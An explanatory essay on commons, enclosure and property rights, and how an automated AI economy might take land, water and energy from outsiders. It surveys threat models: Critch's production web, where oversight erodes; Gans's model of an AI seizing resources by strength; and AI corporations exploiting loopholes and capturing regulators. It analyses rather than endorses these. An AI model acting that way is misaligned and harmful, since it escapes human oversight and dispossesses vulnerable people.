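# How an AI-driven economy might claim land, water, energy and minerals from people outside it

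## Commons, enclosure and living outside the market

A commons is a resource that a community uses under shared rules or customs, such as a village pasture, a fishing ground or a wood where households cut their fuel. Enclosure lets an owner exclude others from a resource that was previously shared or used by custom. Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) argue that an economy run mostly by machines could become productive enough to take the land, water, energy and minerals that other people live on, even if no one intended to harm them. How easily it could do so depends on what kind of claim those people have to the resources they use. Economists, lawyers and political scientists have debated such claims for decades, mostly in relation to fisheries, pastures and forests.

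### One pasture and the ways to hold it

Suppose a village of forty households has one pasture. Whatever the law, keeping people and animals off it takes a great deal of fencing or guarding, and grass that one cow has eaten is not there for the next. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who received the Nobel prize in economics in 2009, spent much of her career studying resources like this. In *Revisiting the Commons* (1999), Ostrom, Burger and colleagues defined a common-pool resource by these two features: excluding people is costly, and one person's use leaves less for the rest. Groundwater, fisheries, irrigation systems and the atmosphere all qualify.

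The term describes the grass and the ground, whoever owns them. The village could hold the pasture as a group and keep strangers off, or one farmer or the state could own it. If nobody enforces any rights over it, the pasture is under open access. *Evolution and Chaos in Property Rights Systems* (Fitzpatrick, 2006) gives the standard legal definition of open access: many people may use the resource, but no person or group has the right to exclude others or to make binding decisions about its use.

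Common property is an arrangement in which a group holds a resource, such as a pasture. Many economists once used the phrase for open access as well. Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop (1975), in *"Common Property" as a Concept in Natural Resources Policy*, called this a contradiction, because property means nothing unless somebody can be kept out. On their account, only members of the group have a right to use the resource. Members hold that right equally, though they don't necessarily take equal amounts, and a member who stops grazing for a year keeps it.

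European villages set the dates when grazing on their pastures began and ended, and allowed it only in daylight. A household could graze only as many animals as it could feed at night and through the off-season. Where that limit did not protect the grass, the village gave each household a quota, which the English called a stint, such as one horse, two cows, ten hogs and six geese.

### Hardin's argument and Ostrom's reply

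The best-known argument about shared resources, Hardin's *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), leaves these rules out. Hardin, a biologist, was writing mainly about population growth and took the pasture as an illustration from an 1833 pamphlet by William Forster Lloyd. He described a pasture "open to all" and a herdsman deciding whether to add one more animal. The herdsman keeps the whole gain from the animal but bears only a fraction of the damage from the extra grazing, which falls on everybody.

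Suppose an extra cow earns its owner £100 and costs the forty households £200 in lost grazing, spread evenly. The owner bears £5 of the damage and gains £95, so the owner adds the cow, and the village as a whole is £100 worse off. More generally, if an extra animal does *d* pounds of damage for every pound it earns, and *n* households share the damage equally, adding the animal benefits its owner whenever *d* is less than *n* and harms the village whenever *d* is greater than 1. With forty households, both happen whenever *d* is between 1 and 40. Holding back does a household little good, because it gives up the full gain while its neighbours go on adding cows. Hardin thought appeals to conscience were worse than useless for this reason, since they reward whoever ignores them.

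Hardin's solution for pastures and other sources of food was private property, "or something formally like it". For air and water, which nobody can readily fence, Hardin wanted laws and taxes, which the essay calls mutual coercion agreed upon by a majority of those affected. The essay concedes that the system of property and inheritance is unjust but argues that "Injustice is preferable to total ruin." Anyone who accepts that ruin is the only alternative will not worry much about the people who lose access to the pasture.

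The arithmetic is correct for a pasture under open access, where nobody can limit the herd. In a village with stints, a household cannot decide on its own to add a cow. Ostrom and colleagues agreed with Hardin that a valuable resource under open access tends towards ruin. But they rejected the claim that users cannot end open access themselves, because people have been doing so for thousands of years. They concluded that tragedies of the commons are "real, but not inevitable". In laboratory experiments, too, the prediction of ruin fails once participants can talk to one another, punish overuse or change the rules.

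Their most striking field evidence is a comparison of grasslands in Mongolia and neighboring parts of Russia and China. Mongolia had let its herders keep their traditional group property and their long seasonal moves. Russia and China had settled herders permanently on state-owned collectives, and China later divided the pasture among households. About three-quarters of the pasture in the Russian part was degraded and more than a third in the Chinese part, compared with a tenth in Mongolia. Because property and movement changed together, the comparison cannot show which of them caused the degradation. It does show that grazing on group property need not degrade land more than grazing under state or private ownership.

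Thirty years after the original essay, Hardin (1998) conceded in *Extension of The Tragedy of the Commons* that the essay's most serious mistake was leaving out the word "unmanaged". But Hardin went on to describe a managed commons as either socialism or free enterprise, which still leaves out a village that manages its own pasture. Ostrom instead studied which self-governing groups last, and listed "design principles" that the durable ones tend to share.

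A governed commons can also turn back into open access as it becomes more valuable. The usual economic theory, which goes back to a 1967 article by Harold Demsetz, is that clear property rights emerge as a resource gains value, because defining and defending them becomes worthwhile. Fitzpatrick argues that this fails in much of the developing world, where state law and local custom compete. Officials or companies claim land under state law but cannot keep local people off it. Local people ignore state law and rely on custom, which newcomers do not respect. Neither side can exclude the other, and a rise in the land's value brings more claimants. If an automated economy came to want a resource, that resource's value would, almost by definition, rise.

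### Property as a bundle of rights

So far the village either holds the pasture or does not. In practice people hold some rights over a resource and lack others. In 1992 Schlager and Ostrom, in *Property-Rights Regimes and Natural Resources*, separated five of them:

- access, the right to enter;
- withdrawal, the right to take something, such as fish, water or grass;
- management, the right to set the rules of use and make improvements;
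- exclusion, the right to decide who may enter;
- alienation, the right to sell or lease the rights of management and exclusion.

Schlager and Ostrom named four positions according to how much of the bundle a person has, and illustrated them from fisheries.

| Position | Enter and take | Manage | Exclude | Sell or lease | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised user | Yes | No | No | No | Alaskan salmon fishers with state permits |
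| Claimant | Yes | Yes | No | No | Net fishers of Jambudwip, an island in the Bay of Bengal |
| Proprietor | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Cod-trap fishers in Newfoundland |
| Owner | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Lobster fishers of Ascension Bay, Mexico |

The Alaskan fishers may sell their permits, but they are still classed as authorised users, because neither they nor their buyers have a say over the rules. Most of the commons that scholars have studied belong to proprietors, who manage the resource and can exclude outsiders but cannot sell it.

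Economists tend to see the lack of a right to sell a resource as a defect. If people can sell it, it can pass to whoever puts it to the most valuable use, and an owner who improves it can recover the cost in the price. But the lack of that right may also protect people who fear losing what they live on. A rich buyer cannot purchase the Newfoundland cod grounds from the fishers one at a time, because no fisher has the right to sell them.

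The right to exclude others matters more in the evidence Schlager and Ostrom collected. Maine law let anyone with a licence catch lobsters, but lobstermen in many harbours defended their own grounds by cutting intruders' traps. Researchers in the 1970s compared three well-defended grounds with three neighbouring ones whose boundaries had become porous. The catch per trap was 60 per cent larger on the defended grounds. Average incomes were also higher, at $22,929 a year against $16,449, though the income figures come from only 27 lobstermen.

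The Maine lobstermen held their grounds de facto, meaning that they enforced the right themselves without legal backing. A right that a court would uphold is de jure. A de facto right works as well as a de jure one until somebody challenges it. After 1920 lobstermen fitted motors to their boats, and crews from the sheltered bays of southern Maine could reach the open-water grounds of other harbours. The defenders cut the newcomers' traps for a while, saw that keeping them out would take permanent conflict, and let them in. Further north, where the coast gave fewer crews a reason to invade, the territories held up better. The lobstermen of Monhegan Island persuaded the state legislature to recognise theirs.

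The fishers of Valença, on the coast of Brazil, fared much worse. The law gave them only the right to enter their estuary and fish it. They had added their own rules, dividing the water between different kinds of gear and drawing lots for the best spots. This worked for several decades, largely because nobody else wanted to fish there. Then the government, hoping to modernise the industry, offered nylon nets to anyone who qualified for a bank loan. The fishers did not qualify, but wealthy people nearby did, and they hired men with no experience of fishing to work the new nets. People were shot and equipment was wrecked, the old rules collapsed, and overfishing went on until everyone abandoned the estuary. The fishers lost their living to people with better equipment and better credit, without any title changing hands.

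### Enclosure

In terms of the bundle of rights, enclosure gives an owner the right to exclude the people who used to share a resource. Those people then lose their rights to enter it and take from it, or keep them on the owner's terms. The owner may be a private person, a company or a state, and an entry in a land register can replace a fence. The English enclosures are the standard example. Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop deny that overgrazing caused them, and reserve the phrase "tragedy of the commons" for what happened to the European peasant, who went from co-equal user of the common land to landless worker on an estate.

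Hardin used "enclosure" more loosely, for any restriction on a resource that had been free to all, including rules against pollution. The narrower sense is more useful here. A village that limits how many animals each household can graze has restricted its pasture without enclosing it, since the same households still decide who grazes there.

In an enclosure, commoners often lose use rights, which are rights to graze, gather, fish or draw water on land they do not own. Many such rights rest on customary tenure, meaning people hold land or water by long local practice, often with no title from the state.

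### Outsiders and the automated sector

The automated sector is the part of an economy in which AI systems and robots do nearly all the work, whoever owns it. Outsiders are people who sell little or nothing to that sector and live on resources it could also use. A cheesemaker who sells only to neighbours is an outsider, despite trading every day. A retired investor who lives on dividends from automated firms is not an outsider, because that income comes from the automated sector.

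Some outsiders own the resources they live on, like a smallholder with legal title to two hectares and a well. An owner can refuse an offer, though a title is little help if a neighbour's pumps drain the well. Others rent or buy, like a tenant farmer or a household that pays monthly for water and electricity. They keep access only as long as they can pay a price they have no say in setting. The rest use land or water by custom. According to UN News (2026), customary lands include forests, grasslands, wetlands and fisheries, and are looked after mostly by Indigenous Peoples, pastoralists and tribal groups.

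Customary users hold 5.5 billion hectares, or 42 per cent of the world's land, but have clear ownership rights over only about one billion hectares, or 8 per cent, according to the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *New global report highlights slow progress in expanding secure land tenure* (2026). Private individuals and companies own around 18 per cent. States legally own more than 64 per cent, including a good deal of customary land. The gap between customary holding and legal recognition is widest in sub-Saharan Africa, where people hold 73 per cent of the land by custom but governments formally recognise only 1 per cent as customary, so a herder there may well be grazing cattle on land the state legally owns.

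These figures measure hectares, not the number of outsiders. Many customary landholders sell crops, timber or their own labour, and the private share includes very large companies. FAO also reports that 1.1 billion people, almost one adult in four, think they are likely to lose rights to some or all of their land or housing within five years. That figure measures fear of loss and covers people in all three positions.

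A single household can own a garden, rent a field and graze goats on a common hillside. People can also be drawn into a market against their wishes. Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop describe hunting and gathering societies that had lived without depleting their resources until a government introduced taxes payable in cash. To get cash, they had to take more from the land and sell the surplus, which damaged the land.

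The automated sector has blurred edges too. A mine with driverless trucks still employs geologists, and it buys fuel and spare parts from firms that employ many more people. One way to measure how automated the mine is would be to trace its spending through all its suppliers and calculate the share that ends up as wages. If that share is half, many people have something to sell to the mine, even if few of them work there. If it is one per cent, hardly anyone does, and people living around the mine have little to offer it besides the land they live on.

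## The argument that an automated economy would take what outsiders live on

The argument has five premises:

1. An automated sector can keep growing while it employs few people and sells little to them.
2. Growth takes land, water, energy and minerals, and only so much of each is within reach.
3. Outsiders hold the resources they live on weakly. They may have no title, no money to match a rival's offer, or no way to stop a neighbour from draining their well.
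4. Resources tend to go to whoever can pay the most for them, or put the most pressure on the people who allocate them.
5. No law, custom or interest reliably stops this.

If all five premises are true, outsiders lose what they live on, even if nobody wishes them harm. Writers who worry about such an economy focus mostly on the first premise and say much less about the third, although it determines who would lose.

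### Growing without workers or customers

In *Ascended Economy?*, the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander (2016) tried to imagine an economy that didn't need people to buy things. In his example, a company makes batteries for electric cars. It replaces its inventor with an algorithm, its workers with robots and its chief executive with software, and each change raises profits. An automated investment fund buys its shares. Eventually the company sells batteries only for trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. If every company went the same way, the result would be what Alexander called an ascended economy, which would go on building mines, railways and factories for no human purpose.

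The simplest version has two companies. One turns steel into mining robots, the other uses mining robots to produce steel, and each accepts the other's product as payment. Alexander doubted that such a loop would arise except by accident, because the first companies have to sell to people, the next have to sell to companies that sell to people, and all of them have human shareholders. But if a hundred layers of companies separated a mine from a customer, each slightly out of line with what the next one wants, the small mismatches might add up until the mine served nobody. Alexander did not expect any of this to happen, mainly because superintelligent AI would probably upend the world before anyone had built an economy around it.

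The economist Robert Murphy replied in *No, Robot Overlords Will Not Take Over* (2016), published by the Foundation for Economic Education, which promotes free markets. Murphy mainly argued that robots cannot multiply without iron ore, which somebody owns. If people own the mines, the robots' operators must offer them something they want. Murphy thought that if machines did spread out of control, the cause would be badly defined property rights, as when cattle overgraze public land.

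A reader commenting on *Mises Defeats the Robot Overlords* (Murphy, 2016), a blog post about the same article, asked what would stop very efficient robots from lawfully buying all the land and raw materials. Murphy answered that robots would stop taking orders only if an owner chose to release them, and that humanity hardly needed to worry about that.

This is a fair answer to whether an economy could escape its owners' control by accident. But a herder whose pasture becomes a mine is no better off because the mine has human shareholders. For outsiders to be at risk, the automated sector only has to be able to do without *them*. It could serve a million rich investors and still satisfy the first premise.

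Murphy's remedy also depends on who gets the property rights. Customary users have clear ownership of only a small part of the land they hold, and a government defining rights over the rest could give them to those users or to someone else.

### What the machines would use up

The AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, described a fuller scenario. Companies adopt software that does their managers' jobs, and those that hold back lose business. Automated companies in materials, real estate, construction and utilities come to trade mostly with one another. Together with robotic manufacturers, they form a "production web" that can run without input from companies outside it. The workers leave with generous retirement packages. Competition law focuses on harm to consumers, and people are getting plenty of cheap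 goods, so it is hard to bring a case against the companies. Arable land, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen eventually run down until people can no longer survive.

Critch tells the story four ways. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, governments demand regular reports from the companies, but countries with looser rules boom, and stricter ones have to relax theirs or fall behind. All four versions end the same way because the same competitive pressure to produce drives them. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one whose result doesn't depend on who takes which step. If that is right, stopping one company would achieve little, since another would take its place.

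The early stages of the story are much better worked out than the last. Critch describes the lost resources as "critical to human survival but non-critical to machines", so the companies ruin fields and water as a side effect of some other activity, not by competing with farmers for them. Critch does not say what that activity is. A reviewer of the post also doubted that its companies would always make the most efficient choice. Large firms can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers can object.

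Critch (2024) returned to the subject in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, which divides the economy into two. The machine economy consists of the industries needed to build and maintain machines: mining, materials, real estate, construction, utilities, manufacturing and freight. The human economy serves people and is of no use to machines. It includes farming, health care, education and entertainment. Critch calls it "industrial dehumanization" when the machine economy flourishes while the human economy withers. Both economies need land, and the same field could grow wheat for the human economy or hold a factory for the machine economy.

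Critch's personal forecast was a 50 per cent chance that humanity dies out this way, through pollution, resource depletion, war or some mixture of them. The same forecast included a further 35 per cent chance of extinction from losing control of one of the first AI systems with general, human-level abilities.

The later post also gives a different cause. Nobody wants the outcome in the production web, but in 2024 Critch expected between 1 and 10 per cent of people to tolerate it knowingly and gain power by doing so, an attitude the post calls successionism. This is based on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, from which Critch guesses that the same share of AI developers would accept human extinction in the service of other goals. That is a thin basis for a forecast about the whole economy. The argument about outsiders doesn't depend on successionism either, since people allow mines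 on other people's land without wanting anyone to die out.

### Richer and still priced out

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how prices might deprive people of what they live on. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Companies produce what people want because people spend their wages on it. If AI systems do the work, the wages stop, and without large-scale redistribution, so does most of the spending that directs production towards human needs.

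"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes two outcomes. Under relative disempowerment, people keep considerable wealth, perhaps through stock or a basic income, but control a shrinking share of a growing economy. They might live better than today while nearly all economic activity serves AI operations. Under absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy as a whole is rich. AI systems could outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, making necessities unaffordable. Companies could also stop maintaining the supply chains people depend on because other customers pay better. Entertainment might be almost free, though, since it requires mostly cheap computation.

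The first outcome can turn into the second when the supply of something is fixed. Suppose a household has an income of £20,000 and spends £5,000 of it on the land that houses and feeds it. Over twenty years its income doubles to £40,000, but the automated sector grows much faster and bids for the same land, raising the rent tenfold to £50,000. The rent now exceeds the household's entire income, so it can no longer afford housing or food. It might look as prosperous as its neighbours until quite late in that period.

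Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate how far such prices would rise, though the argument depends heavily on it. It also depends on whether people could still find something to sell, as the theory of comparative advantage suggests they could. Their account fits people who live on wages today and would become outsiders by losing them. A herder with no wages to lose would be affected differently, because higher land values would give someone with more influence a reason to want the pasture.

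### Three ways to lose land or water

"Taking" a resource can mean at least three things, and the premises play a different role in each. The differences are easiest to see with three people from the previous section: a tenant farmer, a herder on customary land, and a smallholder with a title and a well.

Tenants can legally lose land by being outbid. If a tenant pays £200 a hectare and a company that wants the land for solar panels offers the landlord £2,000, the tenant has to leave when the lease ends. Outbidding happens on a huge scale in the fastest version of the production web scenario, where an automated organisation that has grown rich on the stock market buys controlling shares in many of the major real estate companies.

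A herder's family may have grazed the same hills for generations even though the state owns them on paper. If a ministry leases the hills to a mining company, the herder becomes a trespasser. The company may pay very little for this reassignment, because the ministry was not using the land and the herder is not a party to the deal. Alexander raised a similar case in asking whether an automated corporation would pave over the Amazon if Brazil had banned it. Alexander expected such a corporation to look for a loophole, and noted that companies already take over the regulators meant to control them.

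A smallholder with undisputed title to their land can still lose their water supply. If a data centre next door sinks a deeper well, the water table can fall below the reach of the smallholder's pump. The production web scenario ends with this kind of depletion.

| Route | What the automated sector needs | What makes outsiders vulnerable | Would a secure title help them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outbidding | More money than the present users | They rent, or need cash badly enough to sell | Yes, if they hold it themselves and can afford to refuse |
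| Reassignment | Influence over officials or courts | The law does not recognise their claim | Yes, as long as the state respects it |
| Depletion | Access to the same water, air or ground | They cannot make a neighbour stop | Very little |

Outbidding relies most on the first premise, because outsiders would need money from wages and sales to bid. Reassignment and depletion can happen whether or not the mine employs anybody. Depletion doesn't need the fourth premise, since nobody pays for the smallholder's water or asks an official for it. It doesn't always need the second either, because a factory can poison a river it has no use for.

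So an objection to one route may not apply to the others. Murphy's point about property rights is a good answer to reassignment, provided that outsiders hold the rights, but a poor one to outbidding, which works through property rights. Evidence that land prices would stay low would reassure the tenant but would not help the smallholder.

### If strength alone decided

All of this assumes that money and law still affect who gets resources. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) models a world where they don't. It starts from an existing model called the jungle, in which nobody trades and a stronger agent can take everything a weaker one has. Human strengths run from 0 to 1. Gans added an AI with a strength above 1 that always has a use for more resources, like the machine in the thought experiment that turns the world into paperclips. This model has only one equilibrium,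 in which the AI holds all the resources.

The argument depends almost entirely on its assumptions. It assumes that using strength consumes no resources and that weaker agents cannot combine against a stronger one. The second assumption excludes most of what protects people in practice, since a court backed by police is a way for weak people to combine. What the AI wants is also an assumption. Gans points out that a paperclip maker that can only use metal would leave everything else alone until it learned to make paperclips out of other things.

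Gans then assumed that the AI must use resources to become stronger. Suppose a hundred landholders have ten hectares each. Becoming strong enough to overcome the weakest requires resources worth 0.2 hectares. Overcoming the next weakest requires another 0.4, the one after that another 0.6, and so on up to 20 for the strongest. The AI stops at the fiftieth landholder, where the extra resources required are worth as much as the ten hectares it would gain. The weaker half lose all their land, while the rest keep theirs. If the resources required rose only a quarter as fast, the AI would take all the land.

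In general, let *f*(*s*) be what a person of strength *s* holds, and *c*(*s*) the cost to the AI of reaching that strength. The AI takes everything if, at every level of strength, *f*(*s*) is greater than *c*′(*s*), the cost of the next small increase. If this condition fails at some level, the AI may well stop partway. Outsiders would probably still lose what they hold, because they are likely to be among the weakest.

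Gans concludes that AIs would remain weak and have to get their resources by voluntary trade, and that this trade cannot make humans worse off. The argument assumes that an AI can become stronger only by building a second AI that specialises in gaining power. The first AI would not build the second, because it would have the same reason to fear it as people have to fear the first. Gans acknowledges that the argument fails if an AI can improve itself while keeping its original goals. The argument also overlooks people who are not party to the trade. When a landlord sells a field to an automated company, both gain, but the tenant has to leave.

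### Shareholders and everyone else

The main objection to the production web is that the shareholders who own it want to stay alive as well as collect dividends. Software that did what a company's shareholders wanted would pay them their profits and warn them if the company's trading partners were ruining the water supply. If it let them die of thirst instead, it would have failed at its basic task. On this view, the production web is a story about badly designed AI, and fixing the design would prevent most of the harm.

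Competition also would not quickly destroy companies that looked after their shareholders. Suppose most companies reinvest 99 per cent of their income, while one reinvests 95 per cent and spends the rest on its shareholders' welfare. If growth rates are proportional to the share reinvested, then by the time the other companies have grown 10,000-fold, this one has grown about 6,900-fold. Its size relative to the others has fallen by less than a third, over an expansion far larger than any in history.

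The reply is that owners may loosen their own control. Suppose a board meets its automated chief executive every week to review decisions. Rival boards drop the meetings and close deals faster, so this board drops them too. Every board would prefer that all of them kept the meetings, but none wants to be the only one that does. The software still follows instructions, but its decisions move further from what the owners would have approved. Critch's 2021 post describes a scenario in which board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them.

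The boards are in the position of Hardin's herdsmen, so Ostrom's answer to Hardin applies to them too. They can agree on rules, or governments can impose some. A handful of governments have authority over most of the largest companies, and few leaders would ignore a credible warning that they were about to die. A reader of Critch's 2024 post similarly argued that people strongly opposed to human extinction hold most economic and political power. The objection therefore seems strong against the version of the story in which everybody dies.

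It does much less for people who own no shares. A company can follow its shareholders' wishes and still drain the water under somebody else's village, if the shareholders live elsewhere and don't object. Some would object, and a few might sell their shares. But shareholders are less likely to oppose a mine on a stranger's pasture than the end of humanity, and they put up with such mines today. Better-behaved AI might make matters worse for the village, because it would be better at getting its owners what they want. Alexander suggested that governments or charities might give every citizen a few shares. That would give the villagers some income, but not enough votes to stop the company from draining their water.

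Democratic government is the more usual way to protect people who own little. In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that writers such as Kulveit and colleagues underrate it. They point out that Marx also predicted that industrial capitalism would end in crisis, and that he was wrong partly because democracies built welfare states. They expect the same tools to keep working: taxes and transfers for people whom growth leaves behind, liability for companies that damage others, and the break-up of companies that grow too powerful. If they are right, the fifth premise is false.

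Those tools fit some routes better than others. A transfer could help the tenant keep up with the rent, and a liability rule could make the data centre pay for the smallholder's water. Before such a rule could help the herder, a court would have to accept that the herder had a right that could be infringed. Voters would also have to keep supporting the transfers, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt that states that depended on taxes from AI companies would keep listening to voters.

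On the fourth premise, Goldstein and Salib agree with the people they criticise. They write that trade moves resources to their "highest-value users, irrespective of who had them first". They count this in favour of markets, because it stops whoever grabs a resource early from controlling it for ever. The same process could equally take a pasture from a village that has used it for centuries. They accept that prices reflect wealth as well as need, and would correct for this by redistributing money. The village might then receive a yearly payment, but it would not get the pasture back.

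## Outbidding, and whether outsiders could live apart

Most tenants pay their rent from wages or from selling what they grow, so whether a solar company can outbid them depends partly on what their work will be worth once machines can do it better. Many economists expect it to be worth a lot, because of the principle of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo set out in 1817.

### Why anyone trades with a slower worker

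The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky works through an example in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In the country of Freedonia, ten hotdogs take 6 hours of work and fifteen buns take 4. In Sylvania each batch takes 10 hours, so Sylvania is slower at both. If each country makes 30 hotdogs and 30 buns for itself, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia instead makes 30 extra buns and swaps them for 15 Sylvanian hotdogs, both countries still end up with 30 of each, but Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

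The saving comes from the difference in what each country gives up. In the time it takes to make one hotdog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns and Sylvania 1.5. Sylvania therefore gives up fewer buns per hotdog, which economists call a comparative advantage in hotdogs. Unless the two ratios are equal, each country has a comparative advantage in something, even if it is slower at making both goods.

The economics blogger Noah Smith applied this to AI in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), which he reposted with clarifications on Noahpinion in 2026. Suppose some amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. The AI is five times as productive as the human at medicine, but it could produce $2,000 of engineering in the hour it spends on an appointment, so it does the engineering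 and the human sees the patient.

Smith argues that this stays true however much computing power the world builds, because a richer world will find more valuable things to do with it. If AI raised output to $10 million a person, rich people would readily pay $2,000 to see a doctor. The argument requires something that limits the supply of AI without limiting people. Computing power fits because human brains and muscles don't use any, but energy and land don't fit because people need them too.

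### When people and machines need the same land

Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, and cars replaced them anyway. Stables took up city land and grooming took up people's time, and that land and time were worth more in other uses. Smith accepts that the owners of AI could bid up the price of energy in the same way until people could not afford electricity or food. Farms that grow crops for sale already use most of the Colorado River's water and sometimes leave nearby households short.

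In his original essay, Smith doubted that this would matter much. He reasoned that something other than energy must be holding back the supply of chips, because the cost of a chip factory doubles roughly every four years while energy prices have barely changed. In the 2026 introduction, Smith, the best-known optimist about wages, gives the exception much more weight. He describes the real danger as AI taking the land and energy that people need, and he calls for laws to limit what data centres can use.

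Ricardo's principle does imply that nobody does worse by trading than they would alone, because nobody has to trade. If Freedonia becomes sixty times faster at making both goods, a Sylvanian can still spend an hour making 1.5 buns, or making a hotdog to sell for up to 2.25 buns, so Sylvanian wages measured in buns have not fallen.

But the example leaves out land. Suppose both countries' bakers rent their premises from the same landlords. A Freedonian baker can now get sixty times as much out of a building, so he can offer far more rent for it than a Sylvanian can. Once Sylvanians have lost their bakeries, what they could make alone falls to almost nothing. They may still find work, and both sides will gain from it, but it might pay them only a penny a day.

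Yudkowsky points to the arrival of Europeans in the Americas. Europeans could gain by trading with Native Americans, but that did not make it more profitable to leave them their land, because what Native Americans could sell was not necessarily worth more than the land.

### How low wages could go

If a machine can do a job, the machine's cost limits what a person can earn doing it. If a hospital can replace an hour of a nurse's work with computing power that would earn £8 elsewhere, it won't pay the nurse more than £8 for that hour. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which AI can do every job and computing power grows without limit. In this model, wages settle at or below the value of the computing power needed to replace each worker, and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

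Even so, total wages in the model are never lower than they were before AI. To show this, Restrepo imagines moving a small group of workers into a "no-AGI zone", where they produce exactly what they did before AI arrived. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do any work people do. Competitive markets already arrange work to produce as much as possible, so moving these workers cannot increase total output. They must already earn at least as much as they would produce in the zone.

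This depends on computing power and human skill being the only scarce resources. As Restrepo acknowledges, if land or energy is also scarce, people in the zone have to compete with the AI economy for it. Restrepo thinks the damage would be limited, partly because AI would help expand the supply of both. Even if it did not, Restrepo argues, wages and returns to land combined would still rise, because "we own these other factors just as we own labor." That is true of people as a whole, but a tenant who owns labour and no land could lose everything that the landlord gains.

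In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an essay for the research group Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett (2025) gives a personal estimate that the chance of wages falling below what a person needs to live on is about 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100. Barnett argues that AI workers could multiply much faster than the factories, equipment and land they work with. Each extra worker would then add less output than the one before, and people competing with AI workers would earn less. But better technology raises wages, so the outcome depends on which effect is stronger.

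Evidence from past automation mostly suggests that it raises wages. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) estimate that a falling labour share accounted for 16 per cent of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019. They also estimate that in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries, labour's share is still above the level at which wages would be highest, so more automation should raise pay. But their data come from economies in which companies could not do without workers, so the estimates are a better guide to the next stage of automation than to a final stage in which companies no longer need workers.

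Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, sets out three conditions that must all hold for people to lose their work as horses did. AI has to work without human involvement, there has to be more computing power than worthwhile tasks to use it on, and it has to be expensive to turn people's messy needs into new tasks. Garicano uses radiologists as an example of the first condition failing. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training them, but their pay has since reached record levels. If any of the three conditions fails, wages are positive in Garicano's model. However, a positive wage can still be as low as £1, and the model leaves out people's need for land to live on.

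A writer for Econlib, an economics website, accepts in a 2026 article that cheaper computing lowers the floor under wages, but argues that computing cannot get much cheaper. The writer says that chips can become only about 140 times denser before their parts are one atom wide, which is less than the drop in the cost of running a given AI system between 2022 and 2024. This comparison is misleading, because shrinking the parts 140-fold in both length and width would fit about 20,000 times as many into the same area.

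### Machines that multiply

Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, built a model in which people and machines compete for something in fixed supply, such as land. It treats them alike: both use up resources to maintain themselves and multiply, and both supply labour. In the simplest version, output is

*Y* = *T*ᵅ(*aH* + *bM*)¹⁻ᵅ

where *T* is the land, *H* people each have productivity *a*, and *M* machines each have productivity *b*. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1, so extra workers on the same land add less and less.

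A machine does the work of *b*/*a* people, so a person earns *a*/*b* of what a machine earns. Suppose machines multiply until one more would only just cover its own upkeep, *s*. The human wage is then *s* × *a*/*b*. If a machine costs £5,000 a year to run and does the work of ten people, a person earns £500 a year. If the next model does the work of a hundred for the same upkeep, the wage falls to £50. Doubling the amount of land would bring in more machines but leave the wage unchanged, because land does not appear in the formula.

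People who own land do well because its rent rises as machines multiply. In the version most favourable to humans, they own everything, including the machines, and live on rent as well as wages. If they don't own everything, Korinek finds that wages and the human population fall towards zero as machines improve, with two exceptions. One is if machines have no use for anything used to produce what people consume, and the other is if they need something that takes human labour to make. Human ownership of the machines would not help outsiders, because they own no shares in them, and a need for human labour would not help them if other people supply it.

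Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, describe an economy in which machines can replace workers completely. Wages need not fall as long as people can build everything that production needs, including more machines. But if land is scarce, real wages fall and landowners take the gains. Workers can lose even if their pay stays the same, because they need land for housing. Rich people might, for example, take over the centre of a city and push workers out to its edges.

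At first the competition might be hard to notice, because machines would mostly drive up the price of things like silicon, which few people buy, and everybody would enjoy cheaper goods. Later machines would compete for land and energy, raising those prices too. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that people facing the higher prices might have too few children to replace themselves, so the result would not have to be mass starvation.

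Automation doesn't have to raise land rents, though. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) models people who divide their spending between automated goods, a good in fixed supply such as land, and other goods. In this model, rent rises only if automation reduces total spending on automated goods. Suppose people have £100 besides their income from land, and always spend as much on land as on other goods. If they spend £60 on automated goods and £40 on other goods, they also spend £40 on land, which returns to them as rent. Then automation halves the price of automated goods. If people buy the same amount of them, they spend £30 and rent rises to £70. If they buy three times as much, they spend £90 and rent falls to £10.

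This is a good reason not to assume that AI will make housing more expensive. It applies less to outsiders, because in Song's model only people use land, and no mines or data centres bid for it.

### One plot and three people

Suppose a plot grows just enough to feed one person, and buying the same food would cost £2,000 a year. An automated company offers £20,000 a year to put machines on the plot. Anyone who looks for paid work can earn £1,000 a year. What happens to the person living on the plot depends on what rights they have to it.

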